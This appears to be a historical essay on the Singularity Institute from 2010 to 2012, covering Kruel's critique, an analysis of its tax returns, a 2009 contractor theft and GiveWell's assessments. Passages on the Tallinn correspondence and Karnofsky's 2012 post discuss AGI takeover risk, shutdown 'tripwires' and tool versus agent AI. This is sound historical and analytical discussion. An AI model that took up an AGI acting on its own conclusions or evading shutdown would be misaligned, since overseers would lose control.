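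Yudkowsky first asked whether Kruel had done the reading. A long reply under the post, evidently his, referred Kruel to Yudkowsky's debate with Hanson about the intelligence explosion and Eric Drexler's book on nanotechnology. Yudkowsky was busy preparing for the Summit and asked others to find the links. He said that Kruel had described an "exponential" and "evolving" AI, and that the institute predicted neither. He wrote that scientists would not review such long arguments because they would gain no prestige by it. He explained the lack of alarm among famous people by saying that good reasoning is very rare and a single mistake can derail it. He added that Kruel had to decide even without better data, since "suspending judgment is not a realistic policy".

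Kruel wanted to see the formulas and variables worked through for someone they had convinced. He wrote that if someone told him a particle collider would destroy the world, he would ask experts with no connection to that person. He did not consider it transparent to point him to thousands of posts.

One defender assumed a 1% chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a century, and that $10 million a year would cut that risk by a tenth. By the defender's estimate, a billion dollars would then save about a million lives, at $1,000 each. (These assumptions actually give about seven million lives, at roughly $140 each.) Kruel replied that he objected to exactly these assumptions, because he could not just make up a figure like 1%. Both had a point, because the figure was a guess, but a donor who refuses to guess and gives nothing is acting as if the chance were close to zero. Two days later,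 a sceptic in the other thread, who had ranked AI well below war and economic collapse, estimated a 30% chance of at least one sudden takeoff, a 10% chance of its happening without safeguards, and a 10% chance of its then going wrong. He called the resulting 0.3% risk "completely unacceptable".

The discussion was more productive when people offered evidence about machines. One commenter cited Rybka, a chess program rated 3265 when Garry Kasparov's peak was 2851, and a circuit, designed by a genetic algorithm, that didn't work without parts connected to nothing. Kruel said this came much closer to what he was asking for than anything before it. On the other side, someone cited optimising compilers, programs that make other programs run faster. Such a compiler can optimise itself, and the faster version can then spend more effort on the next round, but the gains soon run out. In the terms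 Yudkowsky later used with Horgan, *k* is below 1 in this case.

Kruel came out of the exchange better than Yudkowsky did. He had got some of the institute's claims wrong, and in January 2011 he called his post outdated, though he kept its conclusions. But a donor should not have to read years of essays to find out why a charity needs money. Kruel asked for an introductory paper, with references, that explained how to estimate the risk. In November 2011 Luke Muehlhauser said that his own new paper was nearly the first to explain the institute's key reasoning clearly, which comes close to admitting that Kruel's request was fair.

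Ben Goertzel, who was trying to build an AGI, made a similar complaint in October 2010, writing that the institute had never properly argued for its "scary idea" that such a machine would probably destroy humanity. His own optimism was no better argued, at least in a line that a commenter quoted under *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, where he suggested that great intelligence might bring "a sense of connectedness with the universe".

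Kruel kept writing about the institute, and in 2012 he maintained an index of his critical posts. When Karnofsky published his case against funding the institute in May of that year, he thanked Kruel and Jonah Sinick, among others, for reviewing a draft.

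## Money: the tax filings and the theft of 2009

Evidence about the institute's money was much easier to get than the evidence Kruel had wanted about a danger that might be decades away. American charities file a yearly return, Form 990, with the Internal Revenue Service, and anyone may read it. In April 2011 Brandon Reinhart, a LessWrong user who had never donated to the institute, downloaded its returns for 2002 to 2009 and copied the figures into a spreadsheet. He posted a draft, *SIAI Fundraising*, which drew 91 comments, and soon replaced it with a corrected version, *SIAI—An Examination*.

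He eventually decided to donate. He also pointed out that the 2009 return recorded a contractor taking $118,803, close to a fifth of the institute's income that year.

### What Reinhart found

The institute took in more than it spent in every year except 2008, when it spent some of its savings from 2007. The Singularity Summit made a surplus in 2010. Most of the institute's money came from a few people. Reinhart had instead expected a charity that lost money, ran its conference at a loss and lived on small gifts from futurism enthusiasts.

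In 2007 Thiel gave $125,000, Zahra $123,000 and Cartmell $75,000, which together made up most of that year's donations. Reinhart warned that the institute would have to cut back if it lost a major donor. He thought the number of donors was growing, but he was relying on what people at the institute had told him and could not yet check it against a tax return.

The number of donors grew, but the institute still depended on a few of them. By about 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had received gifts from 4,488 donors since 2000, according to its *Transparency and Financials*, and ten of them had each given at least $500,000. Donations reached $25.8 million in 2021, when one of the ten, an anonymous cryptocurrency investor, made a gift. They fell to $1.6 million the next year.

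The Summit impressed Reinhart most. The 2007 event had cost $101,577, but once the institute began selling tickets and finding sponsors, income kept up with costs. Reinhart argued that if the Summit paid for itself, any donor or researcher it attracted cost the institute nothing. That is true only if the Summit's costs include staff time, which he could not see clearly because the tax return spread the cost of each Summit over several headings. He asked the institute to itemise its programme spending in more detail than the law required.

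He was too generous in places. He took the growth of the institute's assets as a sign that it used its money well, but a charity's assets grow whenever it spends less than it receives, even if it spends the money badly. He called the allocation of funds "highly efficient", though his only measures of what the spending had achieved were attendance figures, press coverage and a list of talks and papers. One commenter thanked him but wanted more on whether the institute's activities were useful.

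Reinhart acknowledged this gap, writing that "tax documents can only tell us so much". He asked how donors would ever verify the value of the core research, and suggested asking GiveWell for advice on judging an organisation. His study is good evidence on the narrower question of how the institute spent its money. Nothing in the returns suggested that its officers were living off it, and the money went roughly where donors would have expected, to salaries, the Summit and the visiting students.

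### Checking the figures

Reinhart found two mistakes in the returns. In the 2004 return, the closing balance was a few dollars too low. (He gave the difference as $4.86, but the two balances he quoted, $32,445.76 and $32,450.41, differ by $4.65.)

The other mistake was larger. By his calculation, the institute should have started 2006 with $165,284, but its return for that year began with $95,105. The $70,179 difference was close to the $72,000 that the 2005 return listed as spending on programmes, so he concluded that somebody had left most of that spending out of the balance. He was confident that no money was missing, because later returns continued from the lower figure. His explanation is likely, though the two amounts differ by $1,821 and he had no ledger to check. If he was right, anyone who relied on the 2005 return would have thought the institute had 74% more money than it did.

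He wrote before the 2010 return was available, so the later returns are a fair test of his account. These figures come from ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a page in the news organisation's database of nonprofit tax returns:

| Year | Donations | Events and programmes | Sales of assets | Spending | Officers' pay | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $756,002 | $158,891 | $0 | $644,669 | $201,200 | $439,831 |
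| 2011 | $664,211 | $282,134 | $0 | $955,744 | $293,547 | $430,443 |
| 2012 | $1,006,055 | $295,086 | $332,324 | $1,314,099 | $239,592 | $752,290 |
| 2013 | $1,329,419 | $1,203 | $365,806 | $702,093 | $221,132 | $1,778,189 |

Reinhart expected 2010 to be the institute's best year yet for donations, and it was. Donations rose 75% from the $432,139 it received in 2009.

He was wrong to think that the Summit's income was still climbing. It brought in $194,686 in 2009, but income from events and programmes fell to $158,891 in 2010. The surplus that pleased him must therefore have come from lower costs. One commenter said the organisers had saved money in 2010 by serving food at a nearby bakery instead of paying for the hotel's catering.

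In 2011, Reinhart praised the institute for paying its officers less while it expanded its programmes, but their pay rose by 46% that year.

He sensibly advised the institute to hold enough money to run for a year. It had about $169,600 at the end of 2009 (its net assets at the end of 2010 minus that year's surplus), or roughly three months of spending at the 2010 rate. By the end of 2012 it had more than it would spend in 2013. This improvement came from the sale of assets in 2012, without which the year would have ended with a deficit of about $12,000. The sale of the Summit that December probably explains at least part of the $332,324.

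### What the officers earned

The tax returns for 2002 to 2005 record Yudkowsky's pay as grants for AI research, with a note that the grants used no public funds because he was also an officer. From 2006 he drew a salary, which rose by 20% in 2008. The 2009 return lists $95,550 for him and $52,083 for Vassar.

Reinhart had guessed that Yudkowsky made about $70,000. Yudkowsky told him that the 2009 figure was wrong because Paychex, the payroll company, had mistakenly paid his January 2010 salary on the last day of 2009. He said his actual salary had been roughly constant from 2008 to 2010. A colleague later confirmed the error.

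The arithmetic supports him. Thirteen equal monthly payments totaling $95,550 would be exactly $7,350 each, or $88,200 for a normal year. Reinhart's draft gave a rise of 7.8% between 2008 and 2009, close to the apparent rise of 8.3% that one extra monthly payment on a constant salary would produce. The 2010 return should show one payment too few, as Reinhart pointed out, but ProPublica's summary for that year gives only the total for all officers.

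Vassar's figure is probably misleading too, but it understates his salary. A commenter thought $52,000 was too little to live on in New York or San Francisco, "or North Dakota, for that matter". But Vassar had been president only since that February, and ten months' pay at $62,500 a year would be $52,083.

Readers argued about whether Yudkowsky's pay was fair. Reinhart compared it with what Yudkowsky could earn as a software developer, which would have been a good deal more. Another reader thought the comparison irrelevant because Yudkowsky was not about to leave for a programming job. In this reader's view, the institute should have paid whatever kept him working well, and a software salary mattered only as a signal to clever young people considering the same path.

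One person suggested that Yudkowsky marry to save about $6,000 a year in tax. He replied, "My salary is my own, to do with as I wish", and refused to discuss it further in those terms. He later explained the amount by saying that he was essential to the mission and that a lower salary would make him spend time and energy on getting by. He wrote that future intergalactic civilizations would think that incredibly stupid.

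Yudkowsky's reason is sound if one already agrees, as most donors presumably did, that his work mattered as much as he thought. For anyone who doubted it, a better question was who set his pay, since he sat on the board. Reinhart's draft noted that the returns did not explain how the institute reviewed performance or adjusted salaries.

Still, the tax returns rule out the suspicion that people were getting rich. One LessWrong commenter recalled that almost half the institute's money had gone to salaries up to 2008, and officers' pay came to 31% of spending in 2010. Neither proportion is shocking for a charity that mainly produced essays and papers. Yudkowsky's pay first passed $100,000 in 2014, so earlier critics were writing about a much smaller sum than the $599,970 he received in 2024, when the institute had $15 million in net assets.

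### The theft

In its 2009 return, the institute attributed the loss to "misappropriation of assets, by a contractor" and mentioned a suit to recover the money. A commenter familiar with the institute's operations wrote that only this contractor had the necessary access to the accounts, that the job required this access, and that the controls on it were "obviously" not sufficient. No public account explains how someone took so much without anyone noticing sooner.

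The theft was a very large loss for an organisation of this size, equal to 19% of its 2009 income of about $628,000, or 27% of the year's gifts. Without it, the institute would have run a surplus for the year and finished 2009 with about $288,000 instead of $169,600, so the contractor took roughly two-fifths of its savings.

A charity has no choice about reporting a loss on this scale to the tax authority. The IRS's *Instructions for Form 990* (2010) count any unauthorised use of a charity's assets, including theft, as a diversion. Charities must report the diversions they discover in a year if the total exceeds the smallest of three amounts:

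- 5% of the charity's gross receipts for the year
- 5% of its total assets at the end of the year
- $250,000

For the institute, 5% of receipts was about $31,000 and 5% of assets was about $8,500. The smaller figure was the reporting threshold, and the theft was about fourteen times that amount. A charity whose loss exceeds the threshold must also describe what happened, how much it lost and what it has done about it, but it should not name the person responsible.

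The IRS had only recently added the question about diversions. For 2008, the institute filed a shorter form that did not include it. In 2009 its receipts exceeded the short form's $500,000 limit, so it had to file the full form. The theft therefore happened in the first year the institute had to answer the question.

### Sums that do not agree

Four public accounts give the size of the loss, and they differ:

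| Account | Sum |
|---|---|
| Police notice, December 2009 | $51,000 |
| The institute's return for 2009 | $118,803 |
| Luke Muehlhauser, July 2012 | $118,000 |
| Bloomberg, 2018 | Almost $80,000 |

The police notice, issued in the month of the arrest, reported charges of embezzlement, larceny and conspiracy. The institute had until the following year to go through its accounts and file its return, so one reader supposed that the theft had turned out to be more extensive than people first thought. This is the simplest explanation of the gap between $51,000 and $118,803, though nobody at the institute seems to have confirmed it. Muehlhauser's figure is the institute's own, rounded down.

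Bloomberg's figure is harder to explain. It might be the part that a court attributed to one person, or the amount that prosecutors thought they could prove, but no public document shows which. It cannot be the remainder after the $51,000 in the police notice, because the two add up to about $131,000, more than the institute said it had lost. The institute's figure is the best one for the total, since the institute had the bank records and was reporting to the tax authority, but it also wanted its money back.

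The accounts also differ on who was responsible. The return mentions a single contractor, while Muehlhauser wrote in 2012 that two former employees had stolen the money. The conspiracy charge in the police notice fits Muehlhauser's account better, since a conspiracy needs at least two people.

### What the institute did about it

The board went to the police. The same well-informed commenter explained that the institute had pressed criminal charges instead of only suing because it wanted a reputation among its own people that would deter further theft. In 2011 the case was still before the criminal court, and most of the money was still missing.

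By then the institute had limited full access to its accounts to the president and the chief operating officer. Board members could view every transaction online at any time, and they reviewed the transactions at their monthly meetings. The board had also changed, and now consisted of Vassar, Yudkowsky and three people who had recently made large donations. The new board was probably the most useful change, because a donor who has given tens of thousands of dollars has a strong reason to read the bank statements.

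In May 2012 Muehlhauser wrote that the institute had consolidated its bank accounts and that three or four people checked them regularly. He credited this largely to an employee hired in December 2009, the month of the arrest. A reader asked whether the institute should also require two people to approve any payment above $5,000 or $10,000. Such a rule could prevent a theft that account checks would catch only afterward.

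Some of Reinhart's readers thought the theft reflected badly on more than the institute's bookkeeping. One called it "totally embarrassing" that an organisation dedicated to protecting humanity had failed to protect itself from an ordinary crime. When asked why the two kinds of risk were related, the reader gave two reasons. If the institute really was reducing the danger of extinction, a theft that held up its work increased that danger. The institute was also teaching a way of thinking that was supposed to help with everyday goals, so a failure at something so mundane counted against the teaching.

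The second reason is better. The institute did not need unusual insight to prevent this theft, though even good reasoners can be stolen from. Small charities are ordinarily advised not to leave one person alone with the accounts. Muehlhauser wrote in 2012 that the solution to almost every management problem he met had been to read expert advice, consult people who had solved the problem before, and do what they said.

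Another commenter argued that if someone could steal the institute's money, someone could also steal its code, and that donors should insist on precautions as strict as those in laboratories that handle the most dangerous viruses. A reader who partly agreed said that one failure of internal controls is evidence of future ones, but pointed out that Yudkowsky's AI work was separate from the Summit and the fellowship programme, and that people more often accused him of too much secrecy than too little. Others added that the institute was not building an AGI. That was a sufficient answer in 2011, when there was no dangerous code to steal, but it would have been a poor one if the institute had started writing some, because the same small group would have been in charge of both the money and the code.

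### The complaint about silence

The institute disclosed the theft to the IRS, and a commenter under Reinhart's draft recalled that Vassar had emailed supporters about it in December 2009. People who asked on LessWrong got some answers, but these were scattered through comment threads, and few came from anyone speaking officially for the institute.

One of Reinhart's readers had already complained about this in 2011. He suspected the institute of keeping quiet out of embarrassment, and he asked for the police report, the contractor's name and a copy of the contract. He also asked how publishing them could harm its chances of getting the money back. There were decent reasons to withhold the name and the contract while a criminal case was open, but they do not explain why the institute could not publish a short statement of what had happened and what it had changed.

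In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, published in May 2012, Karnofsky asked for an authorised account that explained the 2009 theft and reported where the case stood, as he had seen none that did so properly. He accepted that the institute might have to leave out some details. He thought a theft that large from such a small organisation pointed to a serious failure in hiring or internal controls.

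Muehlhauser replied in July that Karnofsky was right to be concerned. He wrote that earlier in 2012 the institute had won stipulated judgments (court orders whose terms both sides have agreed to) requiring both people to repay everything they had stolen, and that it had so far recovered several thousand dollars. He added that the institute now had fewer accounts to watch, and that they were checked by at least three staff members and by a treasurer who was neither on the staff nor on the board.

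This was roughly what Karnofsky had requested, two and a half years after the theft. A judgment is also worth only what the debtor can pay. Several thousand dollars is a small fraction of $118,000, and ProPublica's summaries of the returns for 2010 to 2012 show nothing under other revenue, where one might expect a large repayment. Any later recovery was either small or recorded under another heading.

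### Whether honesty cost it donors

In the discussion of his reply, Muehlhauser said that thefts like this were more common than they seemed, because many charities never report them. He knew of one that had lost more than the institute and had told nobody, since donors would punish it for the theft and give it no credit for admitting it. He expected donors to treat the institute the same way. A reader objected that dishonesty at other charities was no reason to excuse the institute, and he answered that he was only lamenting the incentive to stay silent.

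Yudkowsky said the board had discussed this before deciding to report the theft. He gave three reasons. The board did not want secrets that somebody could expose, and it thought it owed donors honesty. He had also read that people who embezzle from charities typically steal from several before one is "heroic" enough to accept the embarrassment and prosecute.

His account gives the board slightly too much credit. The loss was far above the reporting threshold, so leaving it off the return would have broken the rules. The board was free to decide whether to call the police, though, and the third reason is a good one for calling them, because a charity that quietly dismisses a thief leaves the next employer at risk of theft.

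In October 2013, The Washington Post published the best evidence on how other charities report such losses. Its reporters searched returns filed from 2008 to 2012 and found more than 1,000 nonprofits that had ticked the box for a significant diversion of assets. About half did not disclose the total they lost, although the instructions require an explanation. The paper's leading example was the American Legacy Foundation, an anti-smoking charity, which reported a loss "in excess of $250,000" when its own estimate was $3.4 million.

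The institute gave more detail than many of these. It reported an exact amount, blamed a contractor and said it was trying to recover the money. Its loss was tiny compared with the cases that made the news, but Legacy managed hundreds of millions of dollars and could absorb $3.4 million much more easily than the institute could absorb $118,803. The Post's count includes only charities that admitted a diversion, so it cannot be used to test Muehlhauser's claim that many stay silent. It does make the claim more believable, because so many of the charities that reported a diversion were vague about the details.

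### The argument over an audit

The 2012 discussion moved from the theft to the institute's accounts more generally. A reader had described Karnofsky's criticism to a friend studying accounting and finance, who immediately asked whether an outside accountant audited the institute's statements. They searched and found no sign of an audit, and the friend said he would never give to an organisation without one. The reader passed this on as a suggestion and made clear that he was not telling others to withhold money.

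Muehlhauser replied that an outside accountant already prepared the tax returns, but the books were not yet orderly enough for an audit. He was hiring a bookkeeper to fix that. An audit would cost money, and he believed most charities of that size did without one. He invited anyone who cared about an audit to earmark a donation for one and promised to honour the earmark. He was also looking into whether a big accounting firm might do the audit for free, a task he ranked about 27th on his urgent list.

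Another commenter wrote that his girlfriend's family ran a smaller company and kept its books in order. The criticism was fair, because even a small charity that doesn't need an audit needs orderly books, and Muehlhauser was admitting that the institute's books were still not fit to audit more than two years after a large theft.

Yudkowsky defended the institute more firmly. He said that outside accounting was expensive, that the IRS standard was to begin once donations reached $2 million a year, and that the institute had recently passed an IRS audit. The $2 million threshold comes from a 2004 California law that requires charities with at least that much yearly revenue to hire an outside auditor. The IRS has no such size requirement. The institute was in California, but its 2012 revenue was $1.6 million, so he was right that it did not have to commission an audit.

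The IRS audit is weaker evidence of good financial controls than it seems, because tax inspectors mainly check whether a charity has followed the rules that go with its exemption. A charity can follow those rules and still let one person move money unobserved.

The institute first chose an independent accountant's review, which is cheaper than an audit. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has published one for each year from 2012 to 2015. In a review, the accountant questions the managers and looks for figures that seem out of line. An auditor also checks balances with the bank, tests a sample of transactions against receipts and considers how the organisation controls its money. A review might have caught a shortfall the size of the 2009 theft, but it would not have tested the controls that let the theft happen.

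The institute's first auditor's report covers 2016, and there is one for every year since, up to 2025. According to ProPublica, 2016 was also the first year the institute's revenue passed $2 million. The institute had reviews done when no law required them, but it did not pay for a full audit until the year California law required one.

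## GiveWell's first look, 2010 and 2011

GiveWell wanted to know what a donation achieved, so orderly books would not have won the institute a recommendation. For years, according to its *Updated thoughts on our key criteria*, GiveWell looked for evidence of effectiveness, cost-effectiveness and room for more funding. Evidence of effectiveness meant data showing that an activity repeated many times does what it should. One of GiveWell's favourites in 2010 was VillageReach, which delivered vaccines to rural clinics in Mozambique, where one can compare vaccination rates before and after. Cost-effectiveness meant improving many lives for little money. A charity, even one doing excellent work, had room for more funding only if the next gift would pay for more good work. In GiveWell's *What characteristics do we look for?* the test is whether the charity has publicly explained what more money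 would change.

The institute could not supply this kind of evidence or a cost per result, because it hoped to change the odds of a single event. But it could have explained what it would do with another $100,000, as any charity can.

### The 2010 post and the argument under it

Karnofsky wrote on GiveWell's blog in June 2010 that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed off discussion of them. He did not think the institute offered donors a strong opportunity to do good, but said he might change his mind in either direction. He planned to learn more and to attend that year's Summit.

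Karnofsky gave most of his reasons in the comments. Paul Crowley, a LessWrong reader, asked how even the best charity for people alive today could match one that slightly lowered the risk of extinction. Karnofsky accepted the literal point but saw "an enormous gulf" between it and the conclusion that people should fund the existing charities for existential risk. He thought none of the plans he had heard was likely to help humanity survive more than ordinary good works, which add to the wealth and skills people can draw on. He also complained that the arguments were "non-contingent", meaning they would sound just as good whatever the facts about the world, the plan or the people carrying it out. This is a good objection, because an argument that supports any group with the right aim gives no reason to choose a particular one.

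Karnofsky also worried about "Pascal's Mugging". The name comes from an essay by Yudkowsky in which a stranger demands a few dollars and threatens a harm so vast that even a tiny chance he is telling the truth seems to make paying worthwhile. Nick Beckstead, the philosophy student who later praised the institute's staff, doubted that the label fitted. He pointed out that a voter in some American swing states has about a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election, yet people don't call voting a mugging. A project with the same chance of cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would lower that risk by one in a billion on average, which is equivalent to saving about seven lives among the seven billion people alive at the time.

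Karnofsky replied that small probabilities did not bother him. He would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the figure. But he had no sense of how likely the projects he had discussed were to work, except that success seemed very unlikely. Beckstead answered that people can often be sure of a minimum probability without knowing the exact figure. He did not know how likely the copper market was to do really well in 30 years, but he would put the chance at no less than one in a thousand. Karnofsky said he could not comfortably put the institute's chance of success above any threshold, however tiny.

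Beckstead's point about minimums works for the danger itself, but less well for the institute's effect on it, because that effect could be harmful. Another commenter had already asked what would happen if a charity trying to reduce the risk ended up ending life. A minimum chance of success does not settle whether to give if there is also some chance that the institute would make things worse.

In August 2011 Karnofsky put his preference for strong evidence more formally in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)*. He treated an estimate of a charity's value as a noisy measurement to be combined with prior beliefs about charities. If charities' values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and one charity's value is estimated at *X* with a standard error of *X*, the best guess is *X*/(*X*² + 1). An estimate of 1 shrinks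 to 0.5, an estimate of 10 to about 0.1, and an estimate of 100 to about 0.01. Under these assumptions, raising an estimate above 1 lowers the best guess, because the standard error grows with the estimate.

Carl Shulman accepted the method but objected to the bell curve, which makes extreme successes almost impossible even though some have happened, such as the eradication of smallpox. A distribution that allows for them would discount large claims less severely. Karnofsky said he had not committed to a particular distribution, and they did not pursue the disagreement further.

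### The interview of February 2011

Before a visit to the Bay Area, Karnofsky asked Michael Vassar whom he should meet. Vassar sent him to Jasen Murray, who ran the Visiting Fellows programme. In Karnofsky's notes of the conversation, the institute was doing these things:

| Who | Work | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Two books on rationality; attending an AGI conference at Google | Contacts for a future Friendly AI team |
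| Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman | Getting the group's ideas into academic publications | Prestige, and contact with other thinkers |
| Peter de Blanc and Steve Rayhawk | Material for the Google conference | Much the same |
| Murray and the Fellows | Models of friendliness, decision theory, and the puzzle of why nobody has seen aliens | Bringing in interesting people for a few months |
| Vassar | The "Persistent Problems Group" | Showing that the institute could solve problems outside AI |

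The theory of how an AI can keep its goals while rewriting its own code accounted for only part of the work.

The Fellows programme cost about $15,000 a month, and the institute thought donations from people the programme attracted almost covered this. The institute spent about $500,000 a year in total and had taken in between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from Peter Thiel. These were rough figures given in conversation, and the spending figure was well below the total on the 2010 tax return.

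Karnofsky asked whether substantially more money would lead to more activity, and was told that the institute had no immediate plans for it. The institute liked to keep a small surplus in case it met somebody worth hiring, and it was thinking about better living and working quarters. The Persistent Problems Group needed money but might end up outside the institute. A project to build a Friendly AI could one day cost several million dollars a year, but the institute had neither the groundwork nor the team. Karnofsky concluded that it was not yet asking for a recommendation. He then considered what to tell its existing donors, using the language of stock analysts to ask whether the institute was a "hold", which they should keep funding, or a "sell".

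He accepted more of the institute's case than most critics did, agreeing that an unfriendly AI was an existential risk and that a Friendly one, if it came first, would do enormous good. But he doubted that this team's work would help. Because he knew little about AI, he gave more weight to the views of people who should know more, and most of them ignored the institute or disagreed with it. Many impressive people spoke at the Summit, but few endorsed the institute's mission and its ability to carry it out. In reply, the institute's side named Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, and said that Tallinn had spent several days going around the Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal and had found none.

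Nobody in the interview proposed a way to measure progress towards a Friendly AI, so Karnofsky suggested testing the staff instead. He argued that if they had rare insight, they should be able to turn it into something outsiders would recognise, such as a patent, a publication or a commercial product. He thought speech recognition and translation software were harmless examples. The institute's representatives partly blamed the lack of achievements on changes of direction, such as dropping the Flare programming language. They also said that publishing generally useful knowledge about AGI could help somebody build a dangerous one. Karnofsky understood this but was still "waiting to see the actual impressive achievements".

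He was right to ask for a test, since the institute had not set itself a clear one. But speech recognition would have been a bad choice, because large companies were already working on it and a correct theory of how an AI keeps its goals would not help a program transcribe speech.

The institute presented the Persistent Problems Group partly as its own test of whether there is such a thing as "skill at making sense of the world", which the group's success would demonstrate. Vassar wanted well-known experts to work out what research had and had not established on popular but confusing subjects, such as nutrition. Murray added that the group would also run experiments and employ promising young scientists full time, free from teaching and grant applications.

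### What readers made of it

In May 2011, Crowley posted a link to the notes on LessWrong under the title *GiveWell.org interviews SIAI*. One reader was surprised that nobody had discussed Karnofsky's main point, that the institute did not seem to be doing anything impressive even if one accepted all its premises, and was disappointed that it had no definite plan for using more money. Another thought the interviewee was unprepared. Someone who had given only £10 said this was because the institute's secrecy left donors with no idea what a donation did.

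One defender argued that the institute needed money in hand to hire the right people as they appeared, and that it could not expand the way a health programme can. This is plausible, and a version of the argument appeared in the interview. A critic replied that the institute still had to make the case, and that a better answer would list what past Fellows had accomplished and name the people it would hire if it could afford to.

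Readers were divided about the nutrition panels. Some wanted a reliable summary of a field full of bad research, and one said that even learning that nobody knows anything useful would save people time. Others thought the plan had little to do with AI. One asked how anybody could tell whether the panel had done its job well, which is a serious problem for a project meant to prove the institute's competence. The reader argued that the competition is already very good in areas where answers come quickly, and that in other areas nobody can see who is reasoning better.

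In the winter of 2011 Louie Helm, the institute's new director of development, disowned the interview. He complained that Karnofsky had picked someone who ran a summer programme and knew nothing about the finances, and compared it to asking a random Boy Scout about the funding of the Boy Scouts of America. Karnofsky answered that Vassar had arranged the meeting with Murray, and that Vassar and Amy Willey, the chief operating officer, had both corrected the notes. Helm admitted that he had not known this.

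A reader of GiveWell's blog asked in January 2012 whether Karnofsky had changed his mind. Karnofsky replied that he still endorsed everything in the 2010 post. He wrote that people at the institute had since implied that it could use more money but had shown no interest in explaining how.

### Tallinn's case for giving

Karnofsky had told the institute that a conversation with Tallinn might change his mind. The two spoke by telephone on 10 May 2011, joined by Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Karnofsky and Tallinn then exchanged emails until 24 June and published the correspondence (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011).

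Tallinn put the chance of people dying in an AGI disaster at 10% or more. He compared himself to someone with a terminal disease, who would rather try an uncertain cure than do nothing and would not care whether it had commercial by-products. He thought the burden of proof lay with those who called the institute's work useless, given how much human intelligence had disrupted the planet in 100,000 years. As a lifelong programmer, he vouched that the staff were very intelligent and immersed in the problem. He knew of at most five groups like theirs.

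He wanted the institute to develop practical safeguards, such as "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut down an AGI if it behaved abnormally. His view on funding was closer to GiveWell's. He thought the institute should work out how to expand the search for answers, but that it seemed to have enough funding for what it was already doing. This assessment from a major donor supports Karnofsky's reading of the February interview.

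Karnofsky said that designing safety tools so far ahead was like trying to design Facebook before anyone used the internet, or even before the computer existed. He reasoned that in any field, including the study of intelligence, a person working with a computer will surpass unaided people before a computer does so alone. By the time anyone can build an AGI, researchers should have much better tools and be able to redo the institute's work quickly. He imagined, for instance, a program that could do only philosophy, but at a superhuman level. The argument does not depend on AGI being many decades away. When Tallinn gave at least a 10% chance of AGI within twenty years, Karnofsky found that reasonable and explained that by "far" he meant the number of inventions still to come.

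Tallinn compared the institute's work to defusing a bomb. Amodei said there might be no bomb, or one so different from what people expected that the steps they thought would defuse it would set it off. Karnofsky thought that people who knew nothing about bombs should not spend their time thinking up ideas for a bomb squad that might not be coming, when there were other important problems to work on.

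Tallinn wanted a plausible account of how the better-equipped team would come about, and did not think one should simply assume it would. In his experience, most developers of narrow AI (programs for a single kind of task) were unaware of the safety problem, and those who knew about it had often learned of it through the institute. Tallinn's argument is the best reply to the Facebook comparison, because better tools don't help people who haven't thought about safety or have no time left to work on it. But it mainly supports spreading awareness. A reader in the LessWrong discussion *GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn* drew the awkward conclusion that 99% of the institute's value might lie in having identified the problem, which it had already done.

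By the end, Karnofsky thought narrow AI would most likely make the institute's work obsolete. He also saw a strong possibility that the framework was wrong and would look silly in fifty years. If an AGI did come first, he expected something like Google Maps, which suggests a route but does not drive the car. Tallinn thought this outcome required too many things to go right. Karnofsky thought the same of the scenario in which the institute's work was useful, adding that any prediction can be rephrased to sound like a long string of conditions.

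### What carried over into 2012

Most of the objections in Karnofsky's long post of May 2012 were already on record:

| Objection | First recorded |
|---|---|
| A tiny chance of a vast benefit is not a good enough reason to give | Comments, August 2010 |
| Few qualified people endorse the institute | Interview, February 2011 |
| Its staff have few achievements that outsiders can recognise | Interview, February 2011 |
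| Its work matters only if many assumptions hold | Tallinn call, May 2011 |
| An AGI could report its conclusions without acting on them | Tallinn call, May 2011 |
| Even an AGI designed to be Friendly would be too dangerous to run | Email to Tallinn, May 2011 |
| The institute had not properly explained the 2009 theft | May 2012 |

In 2011, Karnofsky remarked in passing to Tallinn that he would not trust research on Friendliness even if it were available, because nobody could be confident enough about a machine that had rewritten itself beyond recognition. In 2012, he made the danger of a supposedly Friendly AGI his first objection.

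Karnofsky had another complaint that he did not include in the 2012 post. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he recalled that in earlier years the institute's staff seemed to think they might build an AGI themselves, well ahead of anyone else. He took this as a sign that they overrated their abilities.

The idea that grew most in importance to Karnofsky was an AI that only reports its conclusions. Until about the middle of 2011, he did not think his disagreement with the institute on this point mattered much, because he assumed that experts had good arguments against the institute and had not bothered to state them. That year he gave the subject more time, partly because GiveWell was looking for ways to judge projects that did not fit its usual criteria, an effort that led to GiveWell Labs. None of the institute's supporters could explain to his satisfaction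 why an AGI would act on its conclusions instead of only reporting them. Friends in technical jobs often found it natural that an AGI would only report them. He began to think his objection might be the argument the experts had never stated.

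## GiveWell's 2012 assessment: the argument about AI

In May 2012, Karnofsky presented his doubts to the institute's supporters in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a post on LessWrong. GiveWell Labs would consider any kind of charity, so GiveWell could no longer say the institute was outside its scope. GiveWell as a whole supported the decision not to recommend the institute, but Karnofsky asked readers to attribute the arguments to him alone. The post evaluated the institute's staff and management and made three objections about AI that, as far as he could find, nobody at the institute had answered clearly in print.

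Karnofsky thought the institute's arguments were too vague for him to claim he had refuted them, since each objection had several possible answers and the institute had never said which one it would defend. Luke Muehlhauser read a draft and largely agreed. He told Karnofsky that the complaints were either correct or mistaken in ways the institute had not explained, and he put the complaint about "tool" AI in the second group.

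### A plan with no trial run

Karnofsky asked his readers to suppose that the institute had built a machine far more intelligent than any person, and that it had a formal argument that the machine's utility function was Friendly. They were also to suppose that a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument. If the institute then switched the machine on and let it reshape the world, Karnofsky thought there was a more than 90% chance that the outcome would be as bad as one caused by an unfriendly AI.

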